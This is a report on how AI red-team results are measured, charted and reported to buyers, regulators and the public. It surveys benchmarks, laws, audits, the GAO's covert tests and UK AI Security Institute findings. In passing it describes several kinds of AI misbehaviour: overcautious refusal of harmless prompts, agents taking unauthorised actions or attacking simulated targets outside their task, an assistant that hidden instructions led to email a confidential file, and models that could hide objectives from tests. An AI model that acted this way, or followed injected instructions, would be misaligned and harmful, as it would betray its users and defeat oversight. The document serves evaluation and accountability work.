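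Even the right average can hide differences between scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% could mean that it cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. The second possibility would matter much more to a company whose work resembles that scenario, so a dashboard should show the average with each scenario's result listed beneath it.

Nvidia helped develop 12 of the 17 benchmarks, which raises a question about independence. Gray Swan has an independence policy and, according to iAfrica, pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. The tracker ranks Nvidia's own Nemotron last on prompt injection, which is somewhat reassuring.

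### Two axes for two kinds of failure

A system that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless. Scale AI's *Fortress* measures both harmful help and needless refusals by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic. For each harmful prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether a response gives usable help. Three AI judges vote on the answers, and the risk score is the average percentage of "yes" answers. The refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refuses. Lower is better for both scores.

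| Model | Risk score | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07% |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42% |
| o3-mini | 30.05 | 5.65% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.41 | 13.16% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49% |

These models are old, but the pattern in their results is still useful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lowest risk score in the table, but it refuses about one harmless prompt in five. Whether it is a better choice than o3 depends on how much needless refusals matter. The choice between o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku is easier because o3-mini has a similar risk score and less than half the refusals. The leaderboard ranks by risk score alone, so these two models tie.

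A scatter plot with risk on one axis and needless refusals on the other would show how systems compare on both. If one system does better on both, readers can prefer it without deciding how to weigh one failure against the other. Adding the scores together would hide the choice of how to weigh them.

For an assistant that acts through tools, completed tasks are a better second axis than refusals. In the experiments Help Net Security describes, a filter called PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than a competing defence but also removed the documents the agent needed. Under one attack, the agent finished only 16% of its users' tasks.

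### Separate views for researchers and policymakers

Engineers and officials need different details from the same result. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public tool with two views of each record. The research view lists settings missing from the record, such as the limit on response length, and shows which differences in set-up might explain conflicting scores. The summary view, meant for regulators, policymakers and other non-technical readers, explains in plain language what a test measures, its main caveat and who reported the result. Both views use the same data.

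The tool also breaks each headline score down by test, subset and scoring rule. In the campaign, a reader could start with the 14% headline score, narrow it to privacy leaks and then to hidden instructions in English, and see the four successes in 20 goals.

The researchers applied the tool to public AI evaluations and found that 48,698 of 50,461 result entries (96.5%) lacked at least one basic field needed to repeat the test. Most of these evaluations were ordinary benchmarks, not red-team exercises. The tool also relies on imported records, so it would count a setting as missing if the import missed it, even if the developer had published it. But the gap is too large to dismiss. Only 1.8% of model and benchmark pairs had results from more than one organisation. Where organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

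The paper's abstract gives 10 interviews and 101,843 results, but its body gives 12 interviews and 101,955 results. The difference is too small to affect the main findings, but it shows why a live dashboard should display the date of its data beside every total.

Interviewees liked the tool, and one said it saved a lot of time. Reuel and colleagues have not yet systematically tested whether the summary view leads to better decisions.

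### Composite scores and hidden weights

A composite score combines several measures into one number, so someone has to decide how much each measure counts. Palo Alto Networks gives each library scan a risk score from 0 to 100 that depends on the number and severity of successful attacks, but its documentation doesn't give the formula. Scans by its attacking agent also produce a "Risk Score", based on how many goals the agent achieved and how complex its techniques had to be. A score of 40 may therefore mean something quite different in each kind of scan.

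Weights can decide which system looks safer. Suppose half of the rival's 18 successes in 200 goals fall in the two most dangerous categories, compared with only one of the assistant's 28:

| Category | Assistant | Rival | Equal weights | Severity weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 35% | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| Help with fraud | 20% | 7.5% | 20% | 10% |
| Privacy leaks | 12.5% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
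| Unauthorised actions | 2.5% | 15% | 20% | 35% |
| Dangerous technical advice | 0% | 7.5% | 20% | 35% |

The composite is the sum of each rate multiplied by its weight. With equal weights, the assistant scores 14% and the rival 9%, so the rival looks safer. With the severity weights, the assistant scores 7.6% and the rival 10.1%, so the assistant looks safer. If the first three categories have equal weights and the last two also have equal weights, the assistant looks safer when the last two together receive more than 60% of the total weight.

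The assistant leads by 2.5 points under the severity weights and the rival leads under equal weights, but neither lead is statistically significant. The 95% interval for the assistant's lead runs from about 3 points in the rival's favour to 8 in the assistant's, and the interval for the rival's lead also includes zero.

A single score with no formula or category results beside it is a warning sign. The designer should publish the weights, let readers change them and say whether the ranking holds under reasonable changes. If it doesn't, the categories should stay separate. A payroll office, for example, might care only about unauthorised actions and privacy leaks, and a general composite score can't reflect those priorities.

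### Radar charts

A radar chart plots each category's value along a spoke and joins the points into a shape. Readers tend to compare the shapes' areas, which depend on the order of the spokes. With the categories in the order of the table above, the assistant's shape has about 2.4 times the area of the rival's. Moving dangerous technical advice between hateful content and fraud makes the assistant's shape about 6% smaller than the rival's, with the same rates.

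Area also exaggerates differences, because doubling every rate quadruples the area of the shape. Readers should check any conclusion that depends on the size of a shape against the numbers. A dot plot with one row per category and a dot for each system avoids both problems and leaves room for intervals.

### Ranks without intervals

Leaderboards give models different ranks even when their scores are close. Beijing-AISI's *Jailbreak Attack Results Leaderboard*, for example, marks the three lowest scores with gold, silver and bronze. If the difference between gold and silver is smaller than the uncertainty in either score, a rerun might swap them.

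A newer list on Scale AI's FORTRESS page takes a better approach, with a margin of error beside almost every score and ties allowed. Even so, a score of 17.04 ± 2.48 shares eighth place while 17.00 ± 2.42 is sixteenth. Their intervals are nearly identical, so the eight-place gap is meaningless.

A system's rank can also change when other systems are added. OpenAI's o3 shared first place in the older FORTRESS table but ranks eighth in the newer list, with the same score of 16.01. A buyer who sees only the rank might think that o3 had become less safe. Readers should be wary when decimals decide the order or when a rank appears without the number of systems. Leaderboards should group systems that the test can't distinguish and show their scores with intervals.

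### Changed tests and old results

A trend line is a reliable measure of changes in a system only if the test stays the same. Palo Alto Networks uses reviewers' corrections to adjust the judge for later scans of the same system. This probably makes the judge more accurate, but a fall in the attack success rate could then be caused by changes to the judge rather than to the system.

The Decoder reported Gray Swan results from 2025 for 1, 10 and 100 attempts. By December 2026, the tracker was using version 2.0 of its prompt injection benchmark, and the press was quoting success within 15 attacks. A trend line joining the two sets of results would mix changes in the models with changes in the test.

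The developer can connect an old test with a new one by running an old version of the system on both. Suppose version 2.3 of the assistant scored 14% on the old goals and version 2.4 scores 16% on a harder set, where lower scores are better. If version 2.3 scores 22% on the harder set, version 2.4 is an improvement, even though its score is above the earlier 14%. The chart should break the line where the goals, judge or settings changed, and plot both results for version 2.3.

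Old results can mislead even when the test is unchanged. FAR.AI's $58 price describes Grok 4.5 in mid-July 2026, but by December Gray Swan was reporting on Grok 4.7, so nobody should use the July price to judge the later model. A result with no test date or exact version is a warning sign. When a new version replaces the tested one, the dashboard should archive the old result or label it "earlier version".

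### Missing results

In early December, the four newest model reports on Gray Swan's tracker contained between 8 and 16 results each. This is normal for a site that adds tests over time, but averaging whatever results were available for each model would give misleading comparisons.

Suppose nobody had tested the rival for unauthorised actions, where it fails 15% of the time. Counting the missing category as zero would lower its overall failure rate from 9% to 6%, and averaging only the other four categories would lower it to 7.5%. Either method would make the rival look safer because its worst category was left untested.

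A warning sign is a system ranked alongside others despite having fewer results. The designer should mark the gap, as in the campaign's coverage table, and rank only systems with complete results. If readers still need a total, a range is less misleading than a single figure. The rival's rate ranges from 6% to 26% when the missing category is set to its best and worst possible values.

### Developers who optimise for the measure

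Once a leaderboard affects sales, developers have a reason to lower the displayed number with as little effort as possible. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, told reporters he hopes the company's tracker will start a "race to the top", according to iAfrica. This can work if making the system safer is the easiest way to improve the number, but it fails if developers can get the same improvement by blocking familiar prompts or refusing more harmless requests.

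The retraining experiment rewarded attack tools for variety but measured only differences in wording. Help Net Security reports that one tool satisfied this measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

Secrecy makes this kind of optimisation harder. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private and collects new attacks through public competitions. One in November 2026 drew 4,508 people, who made 5.7 million attempts. But outsiders can't check the private goals, as Chouldechova and colleagues did with an older set, to see whether they are really harmful. An independent reviewer could inspect them under a confidentiality agreement.

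FAR.AI is more open and describes the kinds of attack a model should resist. Developers who fix those weaknesses make real improvements, but as more models pass, the test will distinguish less well between them. Timm and colleagues plan to revise both the attacks and the standard over time.

The clearest sign that a developer has optimised for familiar tests is a lower attack success rate on those tests than on new ones. Suppose an outside tester keeps 200 goals that the assistant's developer never sees. After three releases, the attack success rate on the dashboard has fallen from 14% to 6%, but the rate on the hidden goals has stayed at 13%. The dashboard should show both rates, and the payroll office should use the 13%.

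## Reporting to regulators and auditors

Regulators use red-team results to check whether a developer has met its legal duties, not to choose a product as a payroll office would. Most of these duties apply only to the largest developers and the most serious harms.

### What the laws require

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones on the market, to evaluate these models, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*). The duty took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce it only from 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

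Signing the EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must still test its model and show in some other way that it complies. Signatories send a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission office that oversees these models. Under the Code's text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the report must include all relevant evaluation results, how the provider ran and scored each test, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs per evaluation. The provider must also explain why it considers the risks acceptable, what would invalidate that explanation, and how it decided to go ahead.

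Five sample transcripts can easily miss important results. If the AI Office received five random transcripts from the invented campaign's 200 attempts, there would be a 47% chance that none showed a successful attack and only a 2.5% chance that they included the one with the emailed file. The Code partly solves this by also requiring any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a systemic risk, and by letting the AI Office ask for more samples.

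Three US states have passed laws for frontier developers, which New York's law defines as those that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report before they release a new frontier model, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* adds that these reports summarise the results of risk assessments and third-party evaluations.

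New York's RAISE Act, as reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, similarly requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can include this information in a system card. Developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less have to publish only basic facts, such as the model's languages and intended uses, not test results.

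Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start in 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

| Rule | What it requires about tests | Who receives it, and when | State in December 2026 |
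|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Adversarial testing, with documentation | Commission checks compliance | Binding and enforceable |
| EU Code of Practice | Full Model Report | AI Office, by the time the model goes on the market | Voluntary |
| California SB 53 | Summary of risk assessments and results | Public, before release | Binding since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Summary of risk assessments and results | Public, by release | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
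| Illinois SB 315 | Summary of risk assessments, plus a yearly audit | Public, before release; audit rules apply separately | Mostly binding from 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |

National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers can register with New York State and that the state's Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

### What the laws leave out

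Probably none of these rules would require the assistant's developer to report the emailed file. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The payroll office estimated its loss at $9 million. Of the campaign's categories, only dangerous technical advice might reach the threshold, and testers achieved none of their goals in that category. The developer could therefore publish a complete and truthful summary for New York that omitted all of the testers' 28 successes.

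The Code is broader, but it concentrates on weapons, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and mass manipulation. Providers must consider other risks, such as privacy risks, only if these arise from the most advanced capabilities and could have a significant effect across the EU. A legal report is therefore a poor substitute for the full results of a red-team campaign.

Red-team findings also don't usually count as incidents. New York requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The definition excludes deception during a test designed to produce it. Without that exclusion, developers would have a reason to avoid testing for deception.

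### From an engineer's record to a regulator's

An official needs to know what the developer claims about the product and whether the evidence supports it, but doesn't need most of the details in an engineer's record. For each claim, the report should therefore give the evidence, the method, the limits of the test, the decision that followed and who made that decision.

The last two are easy to leave out. If the developer reports only that the assistant leaked a file and that engineers added an approval step, an official still doesn't know who decided that the remaining risk was acceptable. The Code asks providers to assign such responsibilities. It describes an arrangement in which at least one executive monitors risk without also running research or product development, so that the person checking a release isn't under pressure to ship it.

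### STREAM and audit cards

Developers also have voluntary checklists for describing their tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting chemical and biological risk evaluations in model reports. Its three lead authors wanted developers to include the details that most help readers interpret the evidence. Each expanded an earlier checklist based on shortcomings they had seen in recent reports, and they then revised the result after expert review.

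A report earns one point for each criterion it fully satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies and none for the rest. For example, if a criterion required a report to state how the developer scored responses, "an automated judge" might earn half a point, since readers would still not know how often the judge was wrong.

The total measures openness rather than safety, so a developer that describes a weak test in full can outscore one that says little about a strong test. The criteria also count equally, although a missing sample size may matter far more than a missing example. Officials should look at which criteria a report fails as well as the total.

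*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three model reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard to find where more detail would noticeably help readers. The reports came out before STREAM, so any gaps don't mean that developers broke a commitment, and developers may have improved their reporting since.

Other reviews, including Kaur's, found that developers often leave out basic information. Reuel and colleagues, who mostly studied ordinary benchmarks, compared cases where a developer and an outside organisation had reported the same kind of result. The outside organisations filled in 16.6% of the basic fields needed to repeat a test, and the developers filled in none.

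*Audit Cards* (2025) argues that no established standard exists for reporting the circumstances of an audit, and proposes a checklist for them. For the invented campaign, these would include who paid the testers, what access they had and whether the developer could edit their conclusions. A result of zero from testers who had two days and no access to the assistant's files is much weaker evidence than the same result from testers who had a month and full access.

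The Code already requires some of this information. Providers must describe the access and resources they gave to evaluators, and explain why they chose them. The Code suggests that 20 business days or more is enough for most evaluations. It also bars providers from storing or analysing an outside evaluator's test inputs and outputs without permission. A provider that kept those inputs could train its model to pass the same test.

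### NIST's guidance

NIST's most relevant voluntary guidance is its 2026 draft guide to benchmark results, discussed earlier. A red-team report also has to describe the attack methods, the number of attempts and how the testers adapted. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) and Generative AI Profile (2024) cover risk management more broadly.

Voluntary guidance can become enforceable if a developer commits to it in a framework that the law requires it to follow. New York requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they incorporate national standards, and to comply with it. If the assistant's developer were covered and promised in its framework to follow NIST's guide or STREAM, breaking that promise could lead to a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. But this also gives developers a reason to promise as little as possible.

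### Can tests support the claims?

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that governments expect assurances that red teaming cannot provide. A red team observes only what a model does. If a model has a hidden objective but behaves well whenever someone tests it, its test record will look the same as that of a model with no hidden objective, however many tests the team runs.

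They accept that behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability, or measure bias and robustness, but they object to claims of absence, such as "this model has no hidden objectives". They call an assurance "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check or if the evidence doesn't support the claim. In an inventory of 21 laws, guidelines and other frameworks, they found none where outside verifiers could check every kind of claim with their usual access.

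Their remedy is to add evidence from inside the model. One source is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise behaviour such as deception from a model's internal activity. They cite probes that caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They propose a voluntary pilot in which a verifier tries to reproduce a probe result and two other internal tests against thresholds set in advance, then publishes the outcome even if the attempt fails.

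The central argument is sound for a model that hides its objective perfectly. A model that recognises only some tests will sometimes reveal that objective, so a clean test record is still evidence, though often weak.

Their reading of the laws is less convincing. They take California's requirement that developers describe their assessments of catastrophic risk to mean that developers must prove a model has no hidden objectives. But a developer can describe an assessment, including its limits, without proving that a danger is absent. They also say that California dropped civil penalties, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

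Seth and Sankarapu's grading of the rules is also inconsistent. They list the same types of access for Article 55 and California's SB 53, yet grade SB 53 as harder to verify. They classify the EU Code as relying on behavioural evidence alone, although under the Code providers should, where appropriate, give evaluators access to a model's internal activity and to versions with the fewest safeguards. They checked only four of the 21 entries against the original texts, and the entry for the Code was not one of them.

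Probes would not be conclusive either. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, a probe with the cited error rates would raise about ten false alarms for every real case it caught. It might also miss kinds of deception absent from its training examples. Seth and Sankarapu consider such fragility the strongest objection to their proposal, and answer it by requiring three lines of evidence to agree. That helps only if the three don't share a blind spot, and the automated judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* often did.

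These laws mostly hold developers to account for their process, which is the best reply to Seth and Sankarapu. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. An official can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, reported them honestly and acted on the results, even if nobody can prove that the model is safe. Seth and Sankarapu concede that the gap may be partly deliberate.

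This reply answers the objection that the laws require the impossible, but readers may still mistake a completed report for proof of safety. Illinois' audits could make that mistake more common. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) distinguishes red teaming, which produces evidence about a model, from an audit, which checks an existing claim. A developer could pass an audit of its compliance while its model had a weakness that no test had found. It would help if regulators followed Seth and Sankarapu's simplest recommendation and separated claims that behavioural tests can support from claims of absence, which those tests can't support.

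### Withholding information

A public report can't include every red-team result, because some would help attackers. Under the Code, the AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, unless national security law requires them, and must keep it confidential. The public gets a summary, from which the provider may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards.

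New York lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can do so safely, and keep the original for five years.

For the emailed file, the developer should withhold the hidden instructions and any customer data. It can normally say publicly that the assistant sent the file, how often and in which version this happened, and whether engineers have fixed the fault. These facts are little help to an attacker once the approval step is in place, and readers need them to judge the risk.

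A black bar doesn't tell a reader whether the developer removed an attack or an embarrassing result. A better mark would be:

"We removed 12 lines of hidden instructions from an email for cybersecurity reasons, because the model still tries to follow them. The removal does not change any count in this report. The full text is in record 17, which will be kept until December 2031."

Readers should be suspicious when a developer removes the number of attempts or successes. These figures rarely help anyone carry out an attack, but leaving them out can hide a poor result.

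### Checking the full record

An auditor should start by checking whether the record is complete. Suppose the true success rate of attacks on the assistant is 14%, and the developer runs five campaigns of 200 goals each but reports only the one with the lowest rate. The reported rate would average about 11%, even though every entry in the report was accurate. To catch this, the auditor can compare the reported tests with computing logs, invoices and the original test plans.

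The developer can also give the auditor a cryptographic hash of the records on the day testing ends. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. The auditor can use the hash to check whether someone has altered the records since that day, but not whether they were complete to begin with.

Next, the auditor counts the 28 successes again and reads some of the 172 attempts that the judge marked as failures. If the judge missed two real successes, an auditor who reads 60 randomly chosen transcripts from those 172 has a 58% chance of finding at least one. With only 172 transcripts, it would be better to read them all.

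The auditor should also repeat the most serious attack on the archived version. The assistant sent the file in 6 of 20 sessions. If the true rate is 30%, ten new sessions have a 97% chance of reproducing the fault at least once. Finally, the auditor compares the public report with the full one to check that each redaction fits its stated reason.

Some material is too sensitive to leave the developer's premises. The auditor can read it there, or run tests in a sealed computing environment that keeps the model's files secret. Seth and Sankarapu think such environments can already support probes on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but not their full set of tests on the largest models. Illinois law sets rules for auditors' access and for keeping and publishing results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

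### The campaign in one table

If a regulator whose remit covers more than catastrophic risk asked for the results of the invented campaign, the developer could answer with this table and attach the full records. The decisions and job titles in the table are also invented.

| Claim | Evidence and method | Limits | Decision and person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2.3 can email a confidential file to an outsider | Hidden instructions succeeded at 1 of 30 goals; the same attack worked in 6 of 20 repeat sessions | English only; no estimate of how often real attackers would try | Withdraw version 2.3 (head of product) |
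| Version 2.4's approval step blocked this attack in testing | File sent in 0 of 60 sessions | Failure rate could still be about 5%; the model tried to send the file in 17 sessions, and a user might approve | Release with outgoing email off by default (chief risk officer) |
| Testers found no dangerous technical advice in version 2.3 | 0 of 40 direct requests in English and Spanish succeeded | Success rate probably below about 7% for such requests; no long conversations; nobody checked whether the assistant recognised the test | Test long conversations before the next release (head of testing) |
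| Attacks achieved about 11% of goals on version 2.3 | Judge marked 28 of 200 as successes; corrected for its errors, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 17% | One attempt per goal; not a rate of harm in ordinary use | Do not use this rate alone to approve a release (head of testing) |
| No claim about hidden objectives | The campaign observed only behaviour | Tests of this kind cannot rule them out | Limit access to email and files (chief risk officer) |

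The last row may look unnecessary, but without it an official might assume that the campaign had covered hidden objectives and found none.

The developer should also write down what would make each claim out of date. For example, the 60 clean sessions would no longer show much if the assistant could also share files by link. The Code similarly requires providers of the models it covers to update a Model Report when new tools, incidents or better tests materially undermine their case that the risks are acceptable. They must give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it internally.

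## Reporting to the public

Most people will learn about a red-team campaign from a headline, a chart or a few sentences. Unlike regulators, they usually can't ask the developer for missing facts, so a short public summary has to cover what the testers tested, under which conditions, how often the system failed, how serious the failures were, and what remains unknown.

### The GAO's covert tests

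In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It dated its report 16 October and released it on 18 November.

The GAO used survey and web traffic data to choose the four platforms, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). It randomly assigned two to a scenario of a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and two to a scenario of an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. The GAO tested each platform once, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

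All four platforms that GAO investigators tested gave them information that could help an attacker, each in less than 12 hours. *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO's summary of the report, says that every test triggered safeguards, such as refusals, but that investigators got past them with common techniques. The investigators then checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

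GAO investigators assembled the plans from the platforms' responses, outside sources and their own experience. They judged the results "largely viable", but IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports several mistakes, including inaccurate maps and a proposed date that didn't match any scheduled event. The investigators changed some checks for safety and did not test every instruction.

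The GAO withheld its prompts, its methods for bypassing safeguards and the name of the platform behind each plan. It agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured one point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance and could not support comparisons between platforms. By the Wilson method, one success in one test is compatible with a true success rate from about 21% to 100%.

The tests are still strong evidence that the safeguards were unreliable against this kind of tester. If each platform had a 90% chance of stopping such a tester, and the tests were independent, the chance of all four failing would be 1 in 10,000. A fair public summary could say that skilled investigators defeated the safeguards on all four platforms, but not how often other people would succeed or which platform was safest.

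### The report and its headlines

The GAO titled its report "Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans", which allows for the investigators' own part in the work. Other headlines gave the platforms a larger role, such as *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026). Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok fail US safety tests* (2026) is further from the report, because the GAO did not set a standard that a platform could pass or fail. MeriTalk came closest to the report, writing that the platforms "helped" and that this happened "during testing".

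The stories themselves also leave out different details. WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), an Associated Press story, includes the map errors and the companies' replies but not the small number of trials. FedScoop reports that each platform was tested once, but it gives the same method for both grid attacks, whereas the GAO lists two different ones.

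Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* quotes Kevin Walsh, who directs the GAO's technology audits, as saying that the two bombing plans were "free of hallucinations". That is hard to reconcile with the mistaken date, which appears to have been in one of those plans. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) reports that both bombing plans had exact dates, and FedScoop reports that only two plans did.

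The GAO's own summary also goes beyond its evidence. In it, the GAO says that the platforms produced plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". The GAO did find that the plans took "less than 12 hours", but "weeks or months" is an estimate. It did not compare its investigators with people working without AI, and it told Anthropic that measuring any speed advantage was outside the investigation's scope, IBTimes UK reports. Yet faster planning is much of the danger the GAO describes, since it also says the information wasn't new.

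Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation, said a terrorist could "log onto an AI platform" and leave with "a concrete playbook" within 12 hours. Her statement leaves out the bypassing techniques, the outside sources and the investigators' experience. A less skilled attacker might take longer or fail, and the GAO acknowledged that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user.

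Readers also need to know the test conditions. The GAO tested consumer models available in spring, including Claude 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, according to Homeland Security News Wire. All four companies said they had improved their products before the report came out. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, added that the GAO had used paid US accounts, which the company treats as lower risk than free or foreign ones.

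### Choosing what to count

OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses to the investigators and said that three, less than 1%, fell short of its policies. By the GAO's count, the one test of ChatGPT succeeded. The counts can both be correct because a plan can draw on a long conversation in which most answers are harmless. If the investigators had asked more harmless questions, the share of bad responses would have been even lower, but the plan would have been just as dangerous. Readers need the GAO's count to learn whether a determined person can get help with an attack.

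Rounding can hide the bad responses altogether. Walsh told an interviewer that one company had divided more than 300 prompts into thirds: those that got harmless answers, those that were refused and those that were redirected to something safer. These thirds account for every prompt, so the breakdown doesn't show the answers that made the plan possible.

OpenAI also ran the old requests on its newer GPT-6 Astra model and reported more refusals, including for the prompts behind the three responses. The GAO's report contains no independent check of this result. Even if the result is right, it is weak evidence that the investigators would fail today, because they could choose each new prompt based on the last answer. A different model would have given them different answers, and they would have tried other prompts.

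Counting the chatbots that failed can hide just as much. SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026) describes an investigation in which CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, ran hundreds of tests with simulated teenage users. The "eight of ten" figure doesn't show how often each chatbot helped. If helping once were enough to be counted, even a chatbot that rarely helped would probably be counted after enough tests.

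A result from the UK AI Security Institute in August 2026 shows how much the choice can matter within one set of tests. AI agents took 19 actions that nobody had authorised, all of them in 10 of the 122 runs.

| Possible wording | Calculation | Likely impression |
|---|---|---|
| "AI took 19 unauthorised actions" | Count of actions | Frequent misbehaviour, with no sense of how many tests there were |
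| "AI broke the rules in 8% of runs" | 10 of 122 | An occasional problem |
| "92% of runs had no unauthorised action" | 112 of 122 | A mostly reliable system |
| "16 unauthorised actions per 100 runs" | 19 divided by 122 | Twice the problem, if readers take it as 16% of runs |

The best short version is "19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs", because readers can work out the other figures from it. But it doesn't show how the actions were spread across the runs. If one run contained ten and the others one each, that might point to one unusual failure. If nearly every affected run contained two, that might point to a tendency to repeat a forbidden action. A count of actions also doesn't show how severe they were, so the summary should describe the worst one.

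### Conditions that belong beside the number

In September 2026 the same institute reported on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a cyberattack on targets outside its assigned task without anyone asking it to. The rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%.

Both figures come from simulated attacks. The Next Web made this clear in its headline, "GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests". Without the word "simulated", readers might think the institute had let the model attack real companies.

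Astra also ran without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous hacking activity, so its 29.2% describes the model rather than the finished product. The comparison with Sol is fair only if Sol ran without its classifiers too, because otherwise the filters could account for some of the more than fourfold difference.

The percentages also need counts, since 29.2% could mean 7 runs in 24 or 292 in 1,000. A sound one-sentence version would include the number of runs for each model, whether its classifiers were on, and the fact that the targets were simulated.

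### Charts that contradict their numbers

OpenAI's presentation of GPT-5 in August 2025 included charts whose bars did not match their labels. In the chart for a coding test, the bar for GPT-5 without extended reasoning was labelled 52.8% but was taller than the 69.1% bar for o3, an older model. The bar for GPT-4o, labelled 30.8%, was as tall as o3's.

Another chart compared how often models deceived users about coding tasks. Its labels showed 50.0% for GPT-5 and 47.4% for o3, but GPT-5 had the shorter bar. OpenAI's written announcement gave GPT-5's rate as 16.5%. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, acknowledged the chart errors and pointed to the correct versions in the announcement.

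The coding chart's numbers were correct, but its bars were wrong. The deception chart had a wrong number on a bar that pointed in the right direction. A reader who trusted the labels over the bars would therefore have been right about coding but wrong about deception. When a bar and its label disagree, readers should look for the written results before believing either.

A bar chart can also mislead when its figures are correct but its vertical axis doesn't start at zero. The invented assistant resisted 86% of attacks and its rival 91%. If the axis starts at 85%, the rival's bar is six times as tall as the assistant's, instead of about 6% taller. Bars should start at zero because readers compare their lengths. A dot plot can use a shorter axis because readers compare positions, but the axis still needs clear labels.

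Even when a bar chart's axis starts at zero, the choice of rate affects how large a difference looks. If an assistant resists 86% of attacks and a rival resists 91%, their bars are almost the same height. Plotted as attack success rates, the same results are 14% and 9%, and the assistant's bar is 56% taller. Attack success rates are better for most safety results, because a change from 98% to 99% resistance looks tiny even though it halves the number of successful attacks.

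The choice of baseline can change whether the attack success rate appears to rise or fall. Suppose the rate on the same goals was 12% for version 2.1 of the assistant, 28% for version 2.2 and 14% for version 2.3. A chart that starts with version 2.2 shows the rate halving, but one that starts with version 2.1 shows a slight overall rise. The developer should show every version it tested or explain why it chose the starting point. Readers should be suspicious if the baseline is the worst result available.

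### Results the public never sees

In October 2024, NIST and the safety organisation Humane Intelligence ran a two-day exercise at a security conference in Virginia, where about 40 researchers attacked AI systems. The researchers reportedly found 139 new ways past the systems' safeguards. NIST never published the completed report, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which relays reporting by WIRED.

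People familiar with the matter said that officials withheld the report to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing similar work had also been very difficult under President Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so this account of the motive relies on unnamed sources. One participant suspected resistance to work on diversity and inclusion. Another theory was that the government's priorities had shifted towards weapons of mass destruction.

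The total of 139 methods is hard to interpret because the report was not published. The exercise covered several systems, including Meta's Llama model, an avatar generator and a security product. Without the report, outsiders can't tell how many methods worked on each system, how serious they were, how many attempts the researchers made, or whether some methods were variations on the same trick.

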